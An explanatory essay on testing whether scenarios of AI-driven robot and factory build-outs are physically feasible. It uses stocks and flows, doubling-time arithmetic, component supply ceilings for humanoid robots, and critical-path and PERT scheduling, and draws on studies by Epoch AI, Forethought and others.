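# Checking whether a scenario's industrial build-out can happen on time: critical paths, stocks and flows, and doubling times

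## What a build-out chain is and what checking one involves

A build-out chain is the sequence of industrial stages, such as a mine, a refinery, a chip plant and a robot factory, that must all work before an end product can be made in quantity. Many scenarios of the world after advanced AI depend on such a chain. In these scenarios, machines learn to do physical work, factories multiply, and within a few years there are tens or hundreds of millions of robots. Checking the chain means working out whether its stages could physically deliver what the scenario needs by the dates it gives.

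In an invented but typical scenario, 100,000 robots become 100 million over five years, while mines, chip plants and robot factories "all double every six months". The arithmetic is right. Five years allow ten doublings, which multiply the starting number by 1,024, slightly more than the required factor of 1,000. The numbers are not extreme for the field either. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Naively extending that trend gave them about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They trusted this figure much less than their others because the trend starts from a tiny and probably anomalous base.

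Year by year, and supposing that no robot ever wears out, the invented claim comes to this:

| End of year | Robots in service | Robots built during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | – |
| 1 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 6.4 million | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 19.2 million |
| 5 | 102.4 million | 76.8 million |

Three-quarters of the robots arrive in the last year, but the claim includes no account of how suppliers would keep up, including the order of events. A robot factory needs chips, the chip plant needs machinery before it can make any, and the machinery makers need metal. If a mine takes two years to open, demand doubles four times in the meantime. The mining company has to believe the forecast enough to break ground when demand is a sixteenth of what it will be on the mine's opening day.

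The claim also leaves out what each stage consumes. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for the torque to lift a limb. The 76.8 million robots in the last year of the invented claim would need about 460 million reducers, some 150 times the roughly 3 million the world now makes each year. Denain and Rivière thought reducer output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under a surge of demand. The last year looks easier by weight. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* put a robot at about 80 kg, which makes that year's total roughly 6 million tonnes, and estimated that converted car plants might produce a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. It also noted that some other input, perhaps a type of sensor, might run short first.

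### Stocks, flows and rates of growth

Most mistakes about build-outs start with a number that nobody has identified as a stock or a flow. A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time that adds to a stock or drains it. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded the modelling field called system dynamics, held that every system contains only these two kinds of variable. *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) explains the difference with a bathtub, where the water in the tub is a stock and the water running in is a flow, and then with company accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit-and-loss statement lists flows. In the table above, the 100,000 robots in service at the start are a stock, and the 300,000 that factories build in the first year are a flow.

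The distinction changes how many robots the factories must build. If "100,000 robots become 100 million" refers to robots in service, the factories must be building about 140 million a year by the end of the five years. If it refers to annual output, they must be building 100 million a year by then, and will have built a little over 70 million in total.

Published doubling times are easy to confuse in the same way. Denain and Rivière's six-month doubling is for a flow, the yearly production of humanoids, which are a new product. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, put the latest doubling of a stock, the number of robots of every sort in the world, at six years. The two figures measure different things, so both can be right.

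Capacity is the largest flow a stage can produce with the equipment it has, and actual output can fall far short of it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics has a factory in Oregon that can build more than 10,000 robots a year. Yet the company expected to ship "hundreds" in 2025. Denain and Rivière treated 10,000 as a target and assumed that the plant would reach 60% of it. A scenario that adds up announced capacities will therefore overstate output, possibly by a lot.

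Build time is the time it takes to physically make or construct something, excluding any wait for a contractor or supplier to become available. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the standard example of a fast build. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gives its build time as 168 days in his technical post *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). Denain and Rivière give eight months, from groundbreaking to trial production. The eight-month figure is safer to use in a chain, because a finished building doesn't help the next stage until it produces cars or robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that a comparable new plant takes two years or more in most Western countries.

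That leaves the growth rate and the doubling time, which are two ways of writing the same thing. A quantity that grows exponentially follows

N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt)

where N₀ is the starting amount, t is time in years and g is the growth rate per year. The doubling time T is how long the quantity takes to double:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

A doubling time of six months means a continuous growth rate of about 1.39 per year. Because a continuous rate compounds at every instant, the quantity quadruples in twelve months, which is annual growth of 300%, not 139%. Likewise, a continuous rate of 0.69 per year means annual growth of about 100% rather than 69%.

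The formula assumes that g is constant, but often it isn't. Denain and Rivière found that production of drones and wheeled robots was growing slightly slower than exponentially, so each doubling takes longer than the last. A doubling time measured over the past few years will therefore underestimate the doubling time over the next few.

### Three questions with separate answers

A check on a build-out chain can answer three questions: when the first unit could come out, how many units could come out in each later year, and how fast the system could keep growing once it makes its own equipment. People often argue about "how fast" a build-out could go without specifying which of these they mean.

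The answers can rank two chains in opposite orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an early chain ships its first robots after one year, at a rate of 100,000 a year, and doubles its output every two years. A late chain ships its first robots at the end of year four, at a rate of 10,000 a year, and doubles its output every six months. At the end of year five, the early chain is making 400,000 robots a year and the late chain 40,000. By the end of year eight, the early chain is making 1.1 million a year and the late chain about 2.6 million. Which numbers a government should look at therefore depends on whether it is worried about year five or year ten.

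Each question also needs its own data. The date of first output depends on which tasks must follow which and how long each one takes. Extra spending brings that date forward only if it shortens a task on the longest sequence. Yearly output depends on the capacity of each stage, the stocks held between stages and the delay before new capacity starts work. Sustained growth depends on how much new equipment a given amount of equipment can make in a year, after replacing what wears out.

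Denain and Rivière's study deals with the first two questions. They imagined a huge surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, and thought manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They judged production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They mostly set aside robots that build robots, so their figures can't be used to estimate how fast a self-expanding industry could grow.

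Binder's post is about that rate. In the comments, he separated "how fast do things grow given the stuff around today?" from how fast they could grow with the same technology but with equipment suited to rapid growth, and said he had computed the latter. A reader had suggested that chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder answered that chips make up too small a share of the capital required. The reader was not persuaded, and thought it would depend on whether heavy spending could make up for long lead times in a very complex industry. Much of this disagreement is about which of the two growth questions to answer. If chips are a small share of capital, they would hardly slow an economy that already has the right proportion of chip plants. The reader's worry about how long today's economy would need to build those plants remains unresolved until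 someone works through the dates and yearly output.

The sequel, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, makes the same separation in a simple model. Each year, investors divert part of the ordinary economy's output into a sector that is staffed entirely by robots and reinvests everything it makes. Diverting more makes the sector larger throughout but doesn't change its eventual growth rate. If the sector doubles every year, doubling the outside investment puts it about one year ahead.

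### Where the tools come from

The tools for checking a build-out chain are all older than the AI debate. Project scheduling is used to work out the dates. In late 1956 the chemical company DuPont began to study how computers could help manage engineering projects, and *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) set out the resulting method for finding the jobs whose delay would delay the whole project. System dynamics, which Forrester created in the mid-1950s, tracks stocks and flows through time. The analysis of sustained growth comes from two sources. The economist Wassily Leontief began in the 1930s to tabulate what every industry buys from every other, and *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), by the mathematician John von Neumann, analysed an economy in which every industry expands at the same steady rate.

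American military planners were the first to use Leontief's tables on a question like this one. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) recounts that they took up the method after 1945 to study how fast industry could remobilise against the Soviet Union. They had to treat the number of workers as more or less given, whereas in the AI scenarios the workers are themselves a product. Binder argues that a country today gains little from building more factories than it can staff, which is one reason it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and that robots able to do any physical job would remove this limit.

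Forethought tentatively concluded in a note that robots building robots could double their number in about a year, and Binder reached a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggested that even a doubling time in months "could well be on the table", provided that factory construction time is not a bottleneck. Someone checking the chain can examine that condition.

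Other economists expect a much smaller effect. In a paper they describe as very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation will make output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without it, and 19% higher by 2060. In their model, the tasks that people still do limit how much automating the other tasks can raise output. Binder assumes that machines can do all or nearly all tasks. A study of mines and factories can show what would follow physically if Binder's assumption is true, but it can't determine which assumption is right.

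### What a check cannot settle

Checking a build-out chain tests whether a timeline is physically consistent. A failed check identifies a specific problem, such as a plant that would have to open before anyone could finish building it, and the scenario's author can then drop the date or defend a shorter build time. If the timeline passes, the check has shown only that the stages examined don't rule it out, and the build-out would still need demand, funding and permission.

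The people who make the fastest estimates accept this. Forethought's note allows that humans may choose not to automate physical labour fully, and Binder writes that "we may choose not to allow it". He also argues that a ban would be very hard to sustain, because any country that permitted the robots would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. He may be right, but this is a political argument, and his input-output tables support it only by showing how large the economic gain could be.

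Demand raises the same difficulty. One reader of Binder's technical post asked who would be buying a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that automated factories could keep expanding whether or not people living nearby wanted their products, and that arms races have no natural limit. Both views are compatible with the same mines and build times.

Factories often produce less than they could. Denain and Rivière observe that most of today's humanoid robots can do little useful work and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. This may be why a plant built to make thousands ships only hundreds. They also describe how wartime governments converted car factories to make military vehicles, and production grew enormously for years. It fell sharply as soon as demand ended.

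## Turning a scenario's story into a graph of dependencies

Most scenarios are prose with a few numbers, so a checker has to extract the industrial chain from the story. The result is a graph in which each point is a stage and each arrow is a dependency, meaning that one stage needs another's output. The procedure has six steps.

1. List every quantity in the text that comes with a date.
2. Fix its unit: a yearly flow, a stock in service, or a capacity.
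3. Start from the end product and work backwards through its bill of materials, the list of parts in one unit. Then do the same for each part.
4. Mark what kind of dependency each arrow is. A stage may need something once before it starts, use it up with every unit it makes, or use it as equipment.
5. Write today's value beside each stage, with its source.
6. Flag every arrow for which the scenario's author gives no number.

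Working backwards from the end product keeps the graph small, because it includes only what that product needs. The fifth part of *The AI industrial explosion* briefly traces dependencies this way. Automated production needs robots and chips. The chips need fabrication plants, which need refined silicon and machine tools. The robots need parts, which need materials. All of these need energy. Someone checking the scenario would then put a number on each dependency.

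Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has about 10,000 unique parts, too many to follow each one, and Elon Musk told investors that it "will move as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part", according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). A sensible shortcut is to leave out the parts that other industries already buy in enormous numbers. Denain and Rivière leave out cameras because the world makes about 7 billion a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The parts worth following have few makers and no other large market. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts standard motors, bearings and battery cells as low-risk because the electric-car industry already uses them at scale. It counts precision gearboxes, force sensors and roller screws (which turn a motor's rotation into a straight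 push) as high-risk.

Current values can be hard to pin down. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026: Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. In a fast-growing chain, an error in the starting value matters much less than an error in the growth rate. The highest count is 1.6 times the lowest, and output that doubles every six months grows by that much in about four months. Over five years, however, output that doubles every ten months instead of every six ends up a sixteenth as large.

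### Three kinds of dependency

A stage needs some things only once, such as a building permit or a grid connection. These dependencies affect when the stage can start but do not enter later calculations.

Some dependencies are inputs that a stage uses up with every unit it makes, so demand for them rises in step with production. A robot factory that doubles its output, for example, needs twice as many motors and twice as much aluminium.

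Equipment stays in place and works again next year. The demand for new equipment therefore depends on how fast output is growing, as well as on how large it is:

new machines per year = (increase in yearly output ÷ yearly output per machine) + (machines in use ÷ machine life in years)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one grinding machine finishes 5,000 gearboxes a year and lasts ten years. Making 3 million gearboxes a year takes 600 machines, of which 60 need replacing each year. If demand for gearboxes doubles within a year, their makers need 600 additional machines as well as the 60 replacements, so orders for machines rise elevenfold, from 60 to 660. A checker who marked this arrow as a per-unit input would miss the jump. Staff are like equipment in this respect, because a factory needs them in proportion to its yearly output and doesn't use them up.

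Equipment links also create loops, because a late stage often makes the tools used in an earlier one. RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon, is a small example. The company said in *Opening RoboFab* (2023) that Digit, the humanoid it makes there, would also work in the plant, moving and unloading totes. Machine tools likewise cut the parts for new machine tools.

A loop of one-time prerequisites is impossible because no stage could start first. An equipment loop can run because some machines already exist, and this year's machines make next year's. A checker can draw this loop without contradiction by giving each stage a separate point for each year, so that an arrow runs from the robots built in 2028 to the factories working in 2029. Equipment loops can make the chain grow, whereas loops of per-unit inputs, such as a power station using some of its own electricity, only raise the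 amount of input needed for each unit.

The loop is easy to draw in the wrong place. *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoids are poorly suited to mass production, where long lines of simple machines, each making a single motion, do better. Using illustrative figures, it describes a device that costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, which gives 1,000 times the throughput for the same money. If the argument is roughly right, the loop that matters runs through machine tools and specialised equipment, and a graph with one arrow from "robots" to "more robots" omits most of what the factory needs.

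### Ten million humanoids a year, traced backwards

Denain and Rivière work backwards from an output of 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times their estimate for 2025. That target is already a yearly flow, so step two is done.

Their figure for floor space starts from RoboFab, which covers 70,000 square feet. At the 60% of target that they assume, it would make 6,000 robots a year, or roughly 0.09 per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. The rest is a division:

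10 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

They equate this to about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At 2,000 construction workers per plant, building them would take 40,000 people. Running them would take about another 40,000 if they were staffed like battery factories, or 80,000 to 120,000 if they were staffed like car plants.

All of this depends on the density, which comes from a target. Denain and Rivière put RoboFab's current output at 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500, the same division gives 1.4 billion square feet. That figure is a poor basis for planning because it describes a plant running far below capacity, but it shows that the estimate depends mostly on the comparison with car factories. Tesla is seeking permits for 5.2 million square feet of new buildings at its Texas site, where it eventually wants to make 10 million Optimus robots a year, according to AutoSpies'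 *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026). Unless Tesla adds more buildings later, that would be some 20 times the density that Denain and Rivière assume. No humanoid plant has yet demonstrated either density.

The number of plants is less certain than the floor space. Twenty plants sharing 110 million square feet would average 5.5 million each, but Tesla says its Texas plant has over 10 million square feet of factory floor (Teslarati, 2022). At 10 million each, 11 plants would be enough, and the construction workforce would fall to 22,000.

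The staffing estimate could be off by much more. Agility Robotics expects RoboFab to employ more than 500 people at full capacity. Scaled up by floor area, that comes to nearly 800,000 people, over six times the top of the range above. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a number above the car-plant range, but set it aside because it ignores economies of scale. They are probably right that a huge plant needs fewer people per robot, but until one exists, the graph should show a range of 40,000 to 800,000. Even the upper figure is small compared with China's industrial workforce, and the fastest builders finish a plant in under a year, so floor space and staffing would delay production of 10 million humanoids a year but not rule it out.

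### How many robots today's parts would allow

A component ceiling is the number of robots that the existing supply of one part could support each year:

ceiling = world output of the part per year ÷ number of that part in each robot

Reducers set the tightest ceilings on humanoid output in Denain and Rivière's study. At six per robot, 3 million planetary reducers a year are enough for 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same ceiling, with 2 million a year and four per robot. Strain-wave (or harmonic) reducers are compact gears for places such as wrists. World output of these is about 12 million, and the ceiling of one million humanoids implies 12 per robot.

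| Component | Humanoids a year that today's supply allows | Growth in supply needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
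| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

A robot needs all of its parts, so the part with the lowest ceiling limits how many robots can be built. That ceiling is about 30 times 2025 output, but only a twentieth of the 10 million.

Every ceiling assumes that the entire world supply of a part goes to humanoids. Denain and Rivière point out that the other buyers won't disappear, so the real ceilings are lower. The method also assumes that existing parts fit the robot, but Musk said in a transcript on AllMind that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus and that Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. Public data on motors, screws, sensors and encoders are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think their output figures for these parts are probably too low. The ceilings based on those figures may instead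 be too low to serve as upper bounds.

The choice of output figure for strain-wave reducers could change which part runs out first. Makers shipped 1.4 million of them for robots in China in 2025, according to an estimate in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand*. That estimate fits the profile of the Chinese maker Leaderdrive for the World Robot Conference, in which the company claims capacity for over a million a year and more than 60% of its home market. At 12 per humanoid, 1.4 million reducers would be enough for only about 117,000 robots. The figure of 12 million is nearly nine times larger, but it covers the whole world and every use, so the two are compatible. A checker should find out who makes and buys the other 10 million before relying on a ceiling of one million robots.

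Supply can also rise quickly. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* reports that the Chinese maker Laifual plans to add capacity for 800,000 harmonic reducers a year, more than half of those 2025 shipments. The German supplier Schaeffler intends to press the parts into shape in seconds instead of cutting them from metal, starting in 2027, according to Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides a bajo costo* (2026). If this works at scale, the graph changes, because the part then depends on presses instead of cutting machines.

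The part with the lowest ceiling today may not be the hardest to scale up. McKinsey considers cycloidal drives easier to scale up than strain-wave drives, although their ceiling in the table is only half as high. It worries most about roller screws, which have three times the ceiling of cycloidal drives, because new capacity for precision parts needs dedicated tooling and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier. So a checker needs to record both how much of a part exists and how fast its makers could add more.

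The ceiling also depends on the robot's design. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly basic humanoid without very dexterous hands, and warn that better hands could raise demand for reducers threefold or more. They say that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, while McKinsey gives 50 for both hands together, plus 28 in the body. If every hand actuator needs its own strain-wave reducer, adding 50 per robot lowers the strain-wave ceiling from one million humanoids to about 194,000, and adding 100 lowers it to about 107,000. Both figures are well below the ceilings for the other reducers. Finger gears are also much smaller than the rest, so existing production lines may not be able to make them.

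Many jobs don't need such hands. Denain and Rivière expect warehousing and light manufacturing to provide much of the early demand, and note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done very precise work with simple grippers. So a scenario can probably use the higher ceiling if its robots take over warehouses, but probably not if they also sew clothes and rewire houses. This dependence on design, in an industry with no standard bill of materials, is one reason CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robots and their components.

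### Where traces go wrong

The most common error is to mistake a stock for a flow. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reported that AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026 and shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year. The half-year figure is a rate of about 19,400 a year, so a reader could easily mistake a headline about AgiBot's "20,000 robots" for a yearly rate. Neither figure is the number of robots in service, because some will have broken down or be waiting for a buyer.

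Each humanoid uses six planetary reducers, so confusing the number of humanoids in service with the number built each year produces an error six times as large in the reducer count. Having 10 million humanoids in service after five years of even production means building 2 million a year, which takes 12 million reducers a year, four times today's supply. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take 60 million.

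Counting one supply twice is harder to spot, because each sum looks right by itself. Four-legged robots use planetary reducers too, and Denain and Rivière put their ceiling at 750,000 a year, which implies four reducers each. Someone who adds 500,000 humanoids to 750,000 quadrupeds has used the same 3 million reducers twice. With H humanoids and Q quadrupeds a year, the real limit is

H ÷ 500,000 + Q ÷ 750,000 ≤ 1

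The 81,000 quadrupeds that manufacturers built in 2025 would leave enough reducers for about 446,000 humanoids, before any other buyer takes a share.

Stopping the trace too early can produce the largest errors. 80,000 Hours based its estimate of about a billion robots a year on the weight of the world's car output. Ninety million cars at 1,500 kg each, halved to allow for conversion losses, provide enough mass for about 840 million robots. Tracing one step further back, to reducers, cuts that figure by a factor of about 1,700 at today's supply. The comparison is a little unfair, since 80,000 Hours allowed several years for industry to adapt and suppliers would expand in that time, but it shows that an estimate based on weight can miss a severe shortage of parts.

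A component's ceiling can also miss limits further up its supply chain. Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade publication, expects thread grinding, the step that gives a roller screw its precise thread, to limit supply through 2027–2028. The roller-screw ceiling of 1.5 million humanoids doesn't account for grinding machines, so it can't show how quickly screw makers could expand. Magnet shortages could limit production even though the ceiling for motors is 4.5 million humanoids a year and McKinsey agrees that motors are plentiful. The powerful actuators in a humanoid's joints need rare-earth magnets, and China has about 90% of the world's capacity to process them. Musk has said that magnet shortages have already affected the production of Optimus.

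## The earliest possible date: finding the critical path

Once a scenario's chain exists as a graph, the first thing to calculate is the earliest date it could deliver. Each task gets a duration, and the critical path is the sequence of tasks from start to finish that takes the longest. The chain can't finish sooner than the total duration of that path.

Two groups in the United States worked out this calculation within about a year of each other. Kelley and Walker developed the critical path method for DuPont's chemical plants, where engineers knew roughly how long each job took. PERT, short for Program Evaluation Research Task, came from the U.S. Navy's programme to build Polaris, a submarine-launched missile with about 3,000 contractors and agencies to coordinate and no earlier project to copy. It uses the same kind of graph but treats each duration as uncertain. The Navy's *Program Evaluation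 Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) explains the method, and *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) describes its use on Polaris.

### Working forwards, then backwards

The durations in this example are invented. One company opens a mine in 36 months while another builds a refinery in 18, and once both are ready they need 3 months to ramp up metal output. Meanwhile, a chip maker builds the shell of a chip plant in 20 months while suppliers deliver its process tools in 18. Once the shell and tools are ready, installing and qualifying the tools takes 12 months, and making the first chips takes another 4. A robot maker builds its plant in 9 months. Final assembly needs the metal, the chips and the robot plant, and takes 6 months to ramp up.

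The forward pass finds the earliest dates. A task can start once the last of the tasks it depends on has finished:

earliest start = latest of the earliest finishes of the tasks it depends on

earliest finish = earliest start + duration

The metal is ready at month 39 (36 + 3), the chips at month 36 (20 + 12 + 4) and the robot plant at month 9. Final assembly has to wait for the metal, so its ramp-up ends at month 45.

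The backward pass starts from month 45 and finds how late each task could begin without moving that date:

latest finish = earliest of the latest starts of the tasks that depend on it

latest start = latest finish − duration

slack = latest start − earliest start

| Task | Duration (months) | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
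| Refinery | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Metal ramp-up | 3 | 36 | 39 | 36 | 0 |
| Chip-plant shell | 20 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Process tools | 18 | 0 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Installation and qualification | 12 | 20 | 32 | 23 | 3 |
| First chips | 4 | 32 | 36 | 35 | 3 |
| Robot plant | 9 | 0 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Final assembly ramp-up | 6 | 39 | 45 | 39 | 0 |

The tasks without slack (the mine, the metal ramp-up and final assembly) form the critical path. A month's delay to any of them delays the finish by a month.

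Slack is easy to count more than once. The table lists three months of slack each for the shell, the installation and the first chips, but these are the same three months. If the builders finish the shell three months late, the installers have no slack left. The process tools can arrive two months late without delaying anything, because the shell won't be ready until then, but any further delay reduces the slack of the whole chip branch.

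The earliest date also depends on whether production needs the new mine. Existing mines could probably supply metal for the first few thousand robots. Month 45 is the earliest date for output large enough to need the new mine. If existing mines or a stockpile can cover the first robots, the metal branch drops out of the graph and the earliest date becomes month 42, set by the chip branch.

Vague milestones cause similar trouble. The U.S. Navy found that its charts used phrases such as "successful test", which it and its contractors could interpret differently. "The chip plant is finished" could mean that the roof is on, that the tools work or that good chips are coming out, and in the example these are 16 months apart.

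### What it takes to finish sooner

Suppose a government fast-tracks the mine, the longest task, and cuts 12 months from it. The metal is now ready at month 27, but the chips still arrive at month 36, so the ramp-up ends at month 42, only three months earlier than before. The chip branch is now critical, and the mine has nine months of slack. Saving the full year would also require cutting nine months from the chip branch, while speeding up the robot plant would save no time.

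Kelley and Walker turned this into a procedure for paying to shorten a project. They gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, the shortest possible at any price. Planners start with every job at its normal duration and shorten whichever critical job costs least per month saved. When a second path becomes critical, they have to shorten a job on each path or one that both paths share.

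With some invented prices, saving a month costs $20 million on the mine, $30 million on the shell, $40 million on the process tools and $100 million on installation. Final assembly costs $60 million a month and can give up only two months. Nothing else on the two long branches can go faster. The cheapest way to bring the finish forward is then:

| Months saved | Tasks to shorten | Cost of each month |
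|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Mine | $20 million |
| 4 and 5 | Mine and shell | $50 million |
| 6 and 7 | Final assembly ramp-up | $60 million |
| 8 onwards | Mine, shell and process tools | $90 million |

Cutting the first few months from a schedule costs little because few tasks are critical. DuPont saw the same thing when it tried the method on plans for a $10 million chemical plant. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and cutting two more months would have added only 1% to the variable direct cost, since only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. But these savings were only on paper, because the company ran the project on its ordinary schedule. Kelley and Walker also conceded that the two months saved at no cost might only reflect padding or errors in the original estimate. The evidence from DuPont's Louisville works is stronger. After maintenance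 crews there began planning shutdowns with the method, the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93.

A scenario with almost unlimited money can therefore expect some quick gains, after which each further month saved costs more than the last. Money can't remove some limits. Kelley and Walker mention a job that could use ten men but has room for only five. They also note that a builder can pay for a quick-setting concrete mix, but can't buy a curing time between that and the ordinary one. Binder's estimates assume robot crews working around the clock, but still include minimum times for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure and a new chip plant to raise its yield, the share of its chips that work. He does assume that advanced AI could shorten the production cycle for advanced chips from about 90 days today to about 30.

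Overlapping tasks can save time without speeding any of them up. The method assumes that each job ends before the next begins, so a planner who wants an overlap has to split a job into parts. Suppose the mine can ship some ore at month 30, six months before it reaches full output. Splitting the mine into tasks of 30 and 6 months lets metal production start after the first task. A small flow of metal is then ready at month 33, and the first robots have to wait only for the chips, which arrive at month 36. Full output still has to wait for the rest of the mine, so this kind of overlap brings forward the first unit much more than it does large-scale production.

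Some overlaps force people to redo work. For activities that can't finish until each has adjusted to the others' results, the U.S. Navy recommended splitting off the parts that can run separately and treating the coordination as a separate task. A robot maker that builds its production line while engineers are still changing the robot's hands would need such a task, but it is missing from a scenario in which design and construction simply run side by side.

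### Build time, lead time and how long factories take

These calculations assume that every crew and supplier is free when the plan calls for them. One of Kelley and Walker's schedules needed 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20%. They found that a project with its own resources could usually keep to its computed schedule. Sharing workers and equipment among several projects was much harder, and they left that problem for later research. An economy-wide build-out is this harder case, because it consists of thousands of projects that share the same suppliers.

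When orders outrun capacity, buyers wait. If a supplier has a full order book, the wait is roughly

queueing time = orders ahead in the queue ÷ units the supplier makes per year

and the lead time is this plus the build time. The two can differ enormously. Binder estimates that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, yet buyers face a backlog of several years. He also puts the building of a ship's hull at 12 months, again behind years of orders.

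Binder enters only build times, which is right for estimating the long-run growth rate. In an economy that already has the right mix of equipment, transformer makers expand along with their customers and no backlog forms. His model already counts the equipment that transformer makers need to expand, so adding today's queue would count the same shortage twice.

In the first few years of a scenario, new orders have to wait behind those already placed. If the chip plant in the example needs a transformer before its tools can be installed, a build time of three months leaves plenty of slack. But if the queue stretches the lead time to 36 months, an invented figure, the transformer delays the tools, and the finish moves from month 45 to month 58 (36 + 12 + 4 + 6). One chip maker could pay to jump the queue, or a government could order its transformer to the front. Other buyers would then wait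 longer, so this can't work for every plant in a scenario that builds thousands of them at once.

More capacity can help everyone. If a new transformer factory takes 24 months to build and another three to make its first transformer, the wait falls to 27 months and the robots' date to month 49. If the factory takes only nine months to build, the transformer is ready at month 12 and delays nothing. For the early years, a checker can reasonably enter the current lead time or the time needed to add capacity, whichever is shorter. The time to add capacity has to include any queue for the new factory's own machinery.

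Deliveries that look minor are also worth entering in the graph. DuPont's ordinary schedulers had listed the deliveries they considered critical for the chemical plant. The team testing the new method ignored the list and entered all 156 deliveries. Only seven turned out to be critical, and the schedulers had missed three of them.

How quickly anyone can add capacity depends heavily on the country. Denain and Rivière give these times for assembly plants:

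| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, at best | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usually | 10–12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Conversion of an existing US car plant | 6–10 months |

Tesla's Shanghai plant, at eight months, is an example of the top row, and Ford's eight-to-ten-month conversion of a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles is an example of the bottom row. Conversion saves a Western manufacturer more than a year, but it saves little time for a Chinese manufacturer that can build a new plant just as fast.

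Constructing the building is often the easier part. Denain and Rivière stress the work inside it, where engineers install and qualify precision equipment and develop the production process. Workers can train during construction, so training needn't lengthen the critical path.

Binder generally takes the fastest demonstrated times, removes all time spent on regulation, and assumes heavy use of prefabricated parts. These assumptions fairly describe what a mature robot economy might manage. But people will have to build a scenario's first factories, mostly under existing rules, so estimates for its opening years should start from the usual times and treat the fastest times as a best case.

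In the example, the choice of build time for the robot plant doesn't change the finish date, because even at a Western 24 months the plant would have 15 months of slack. But times for assembly plants are no guide to the long branches. Binder allows extra commissioning time for industries such as metals, refining and chips, where a completed plant can take months to reach normal operation. A scenario that applies Shanghai's eight months to every stage is probably right only about the assembly plant, which has the least effect on the finish date.

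### Uncertain durations and the bias at joins

All the durations so far have been single numbers, and real ones vary. PERT asks the engineers responsible for a task for three estimates: an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b, which perhaps one similar task in a hundred would need. It then calculates

expected time = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

standard deviation = (b − a) ÷ 6

where the standard deviation measures how widely the actual time might vary. If the mine will most likely take 36 months but could take as few as 30 or as many as 60, the expected time is 39 months and the standard deviation is 5. Because things can go wrong by much more than they can go right, the expected finish of the whole chain moves from month 45 to month 48.

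The U.S. Navy made this adjustment because its team thought that tasks ran over their likely times more often than they finished early. The formula had little data behind it, and the team said it had chosen the shape of the distribution by intuition. It also warned against copying durations from plans and contracts, which were often written in haste and under other pressures, and preferred to ask the technicians who would do the work. The same caution applies to the opening dates that companies announce for mines and factories.

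A larger error appears wherever branches join. Final assembly in the example needs the metal, the chips and the robot plant. If each branch has a 70% chance of being ready on time, and the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

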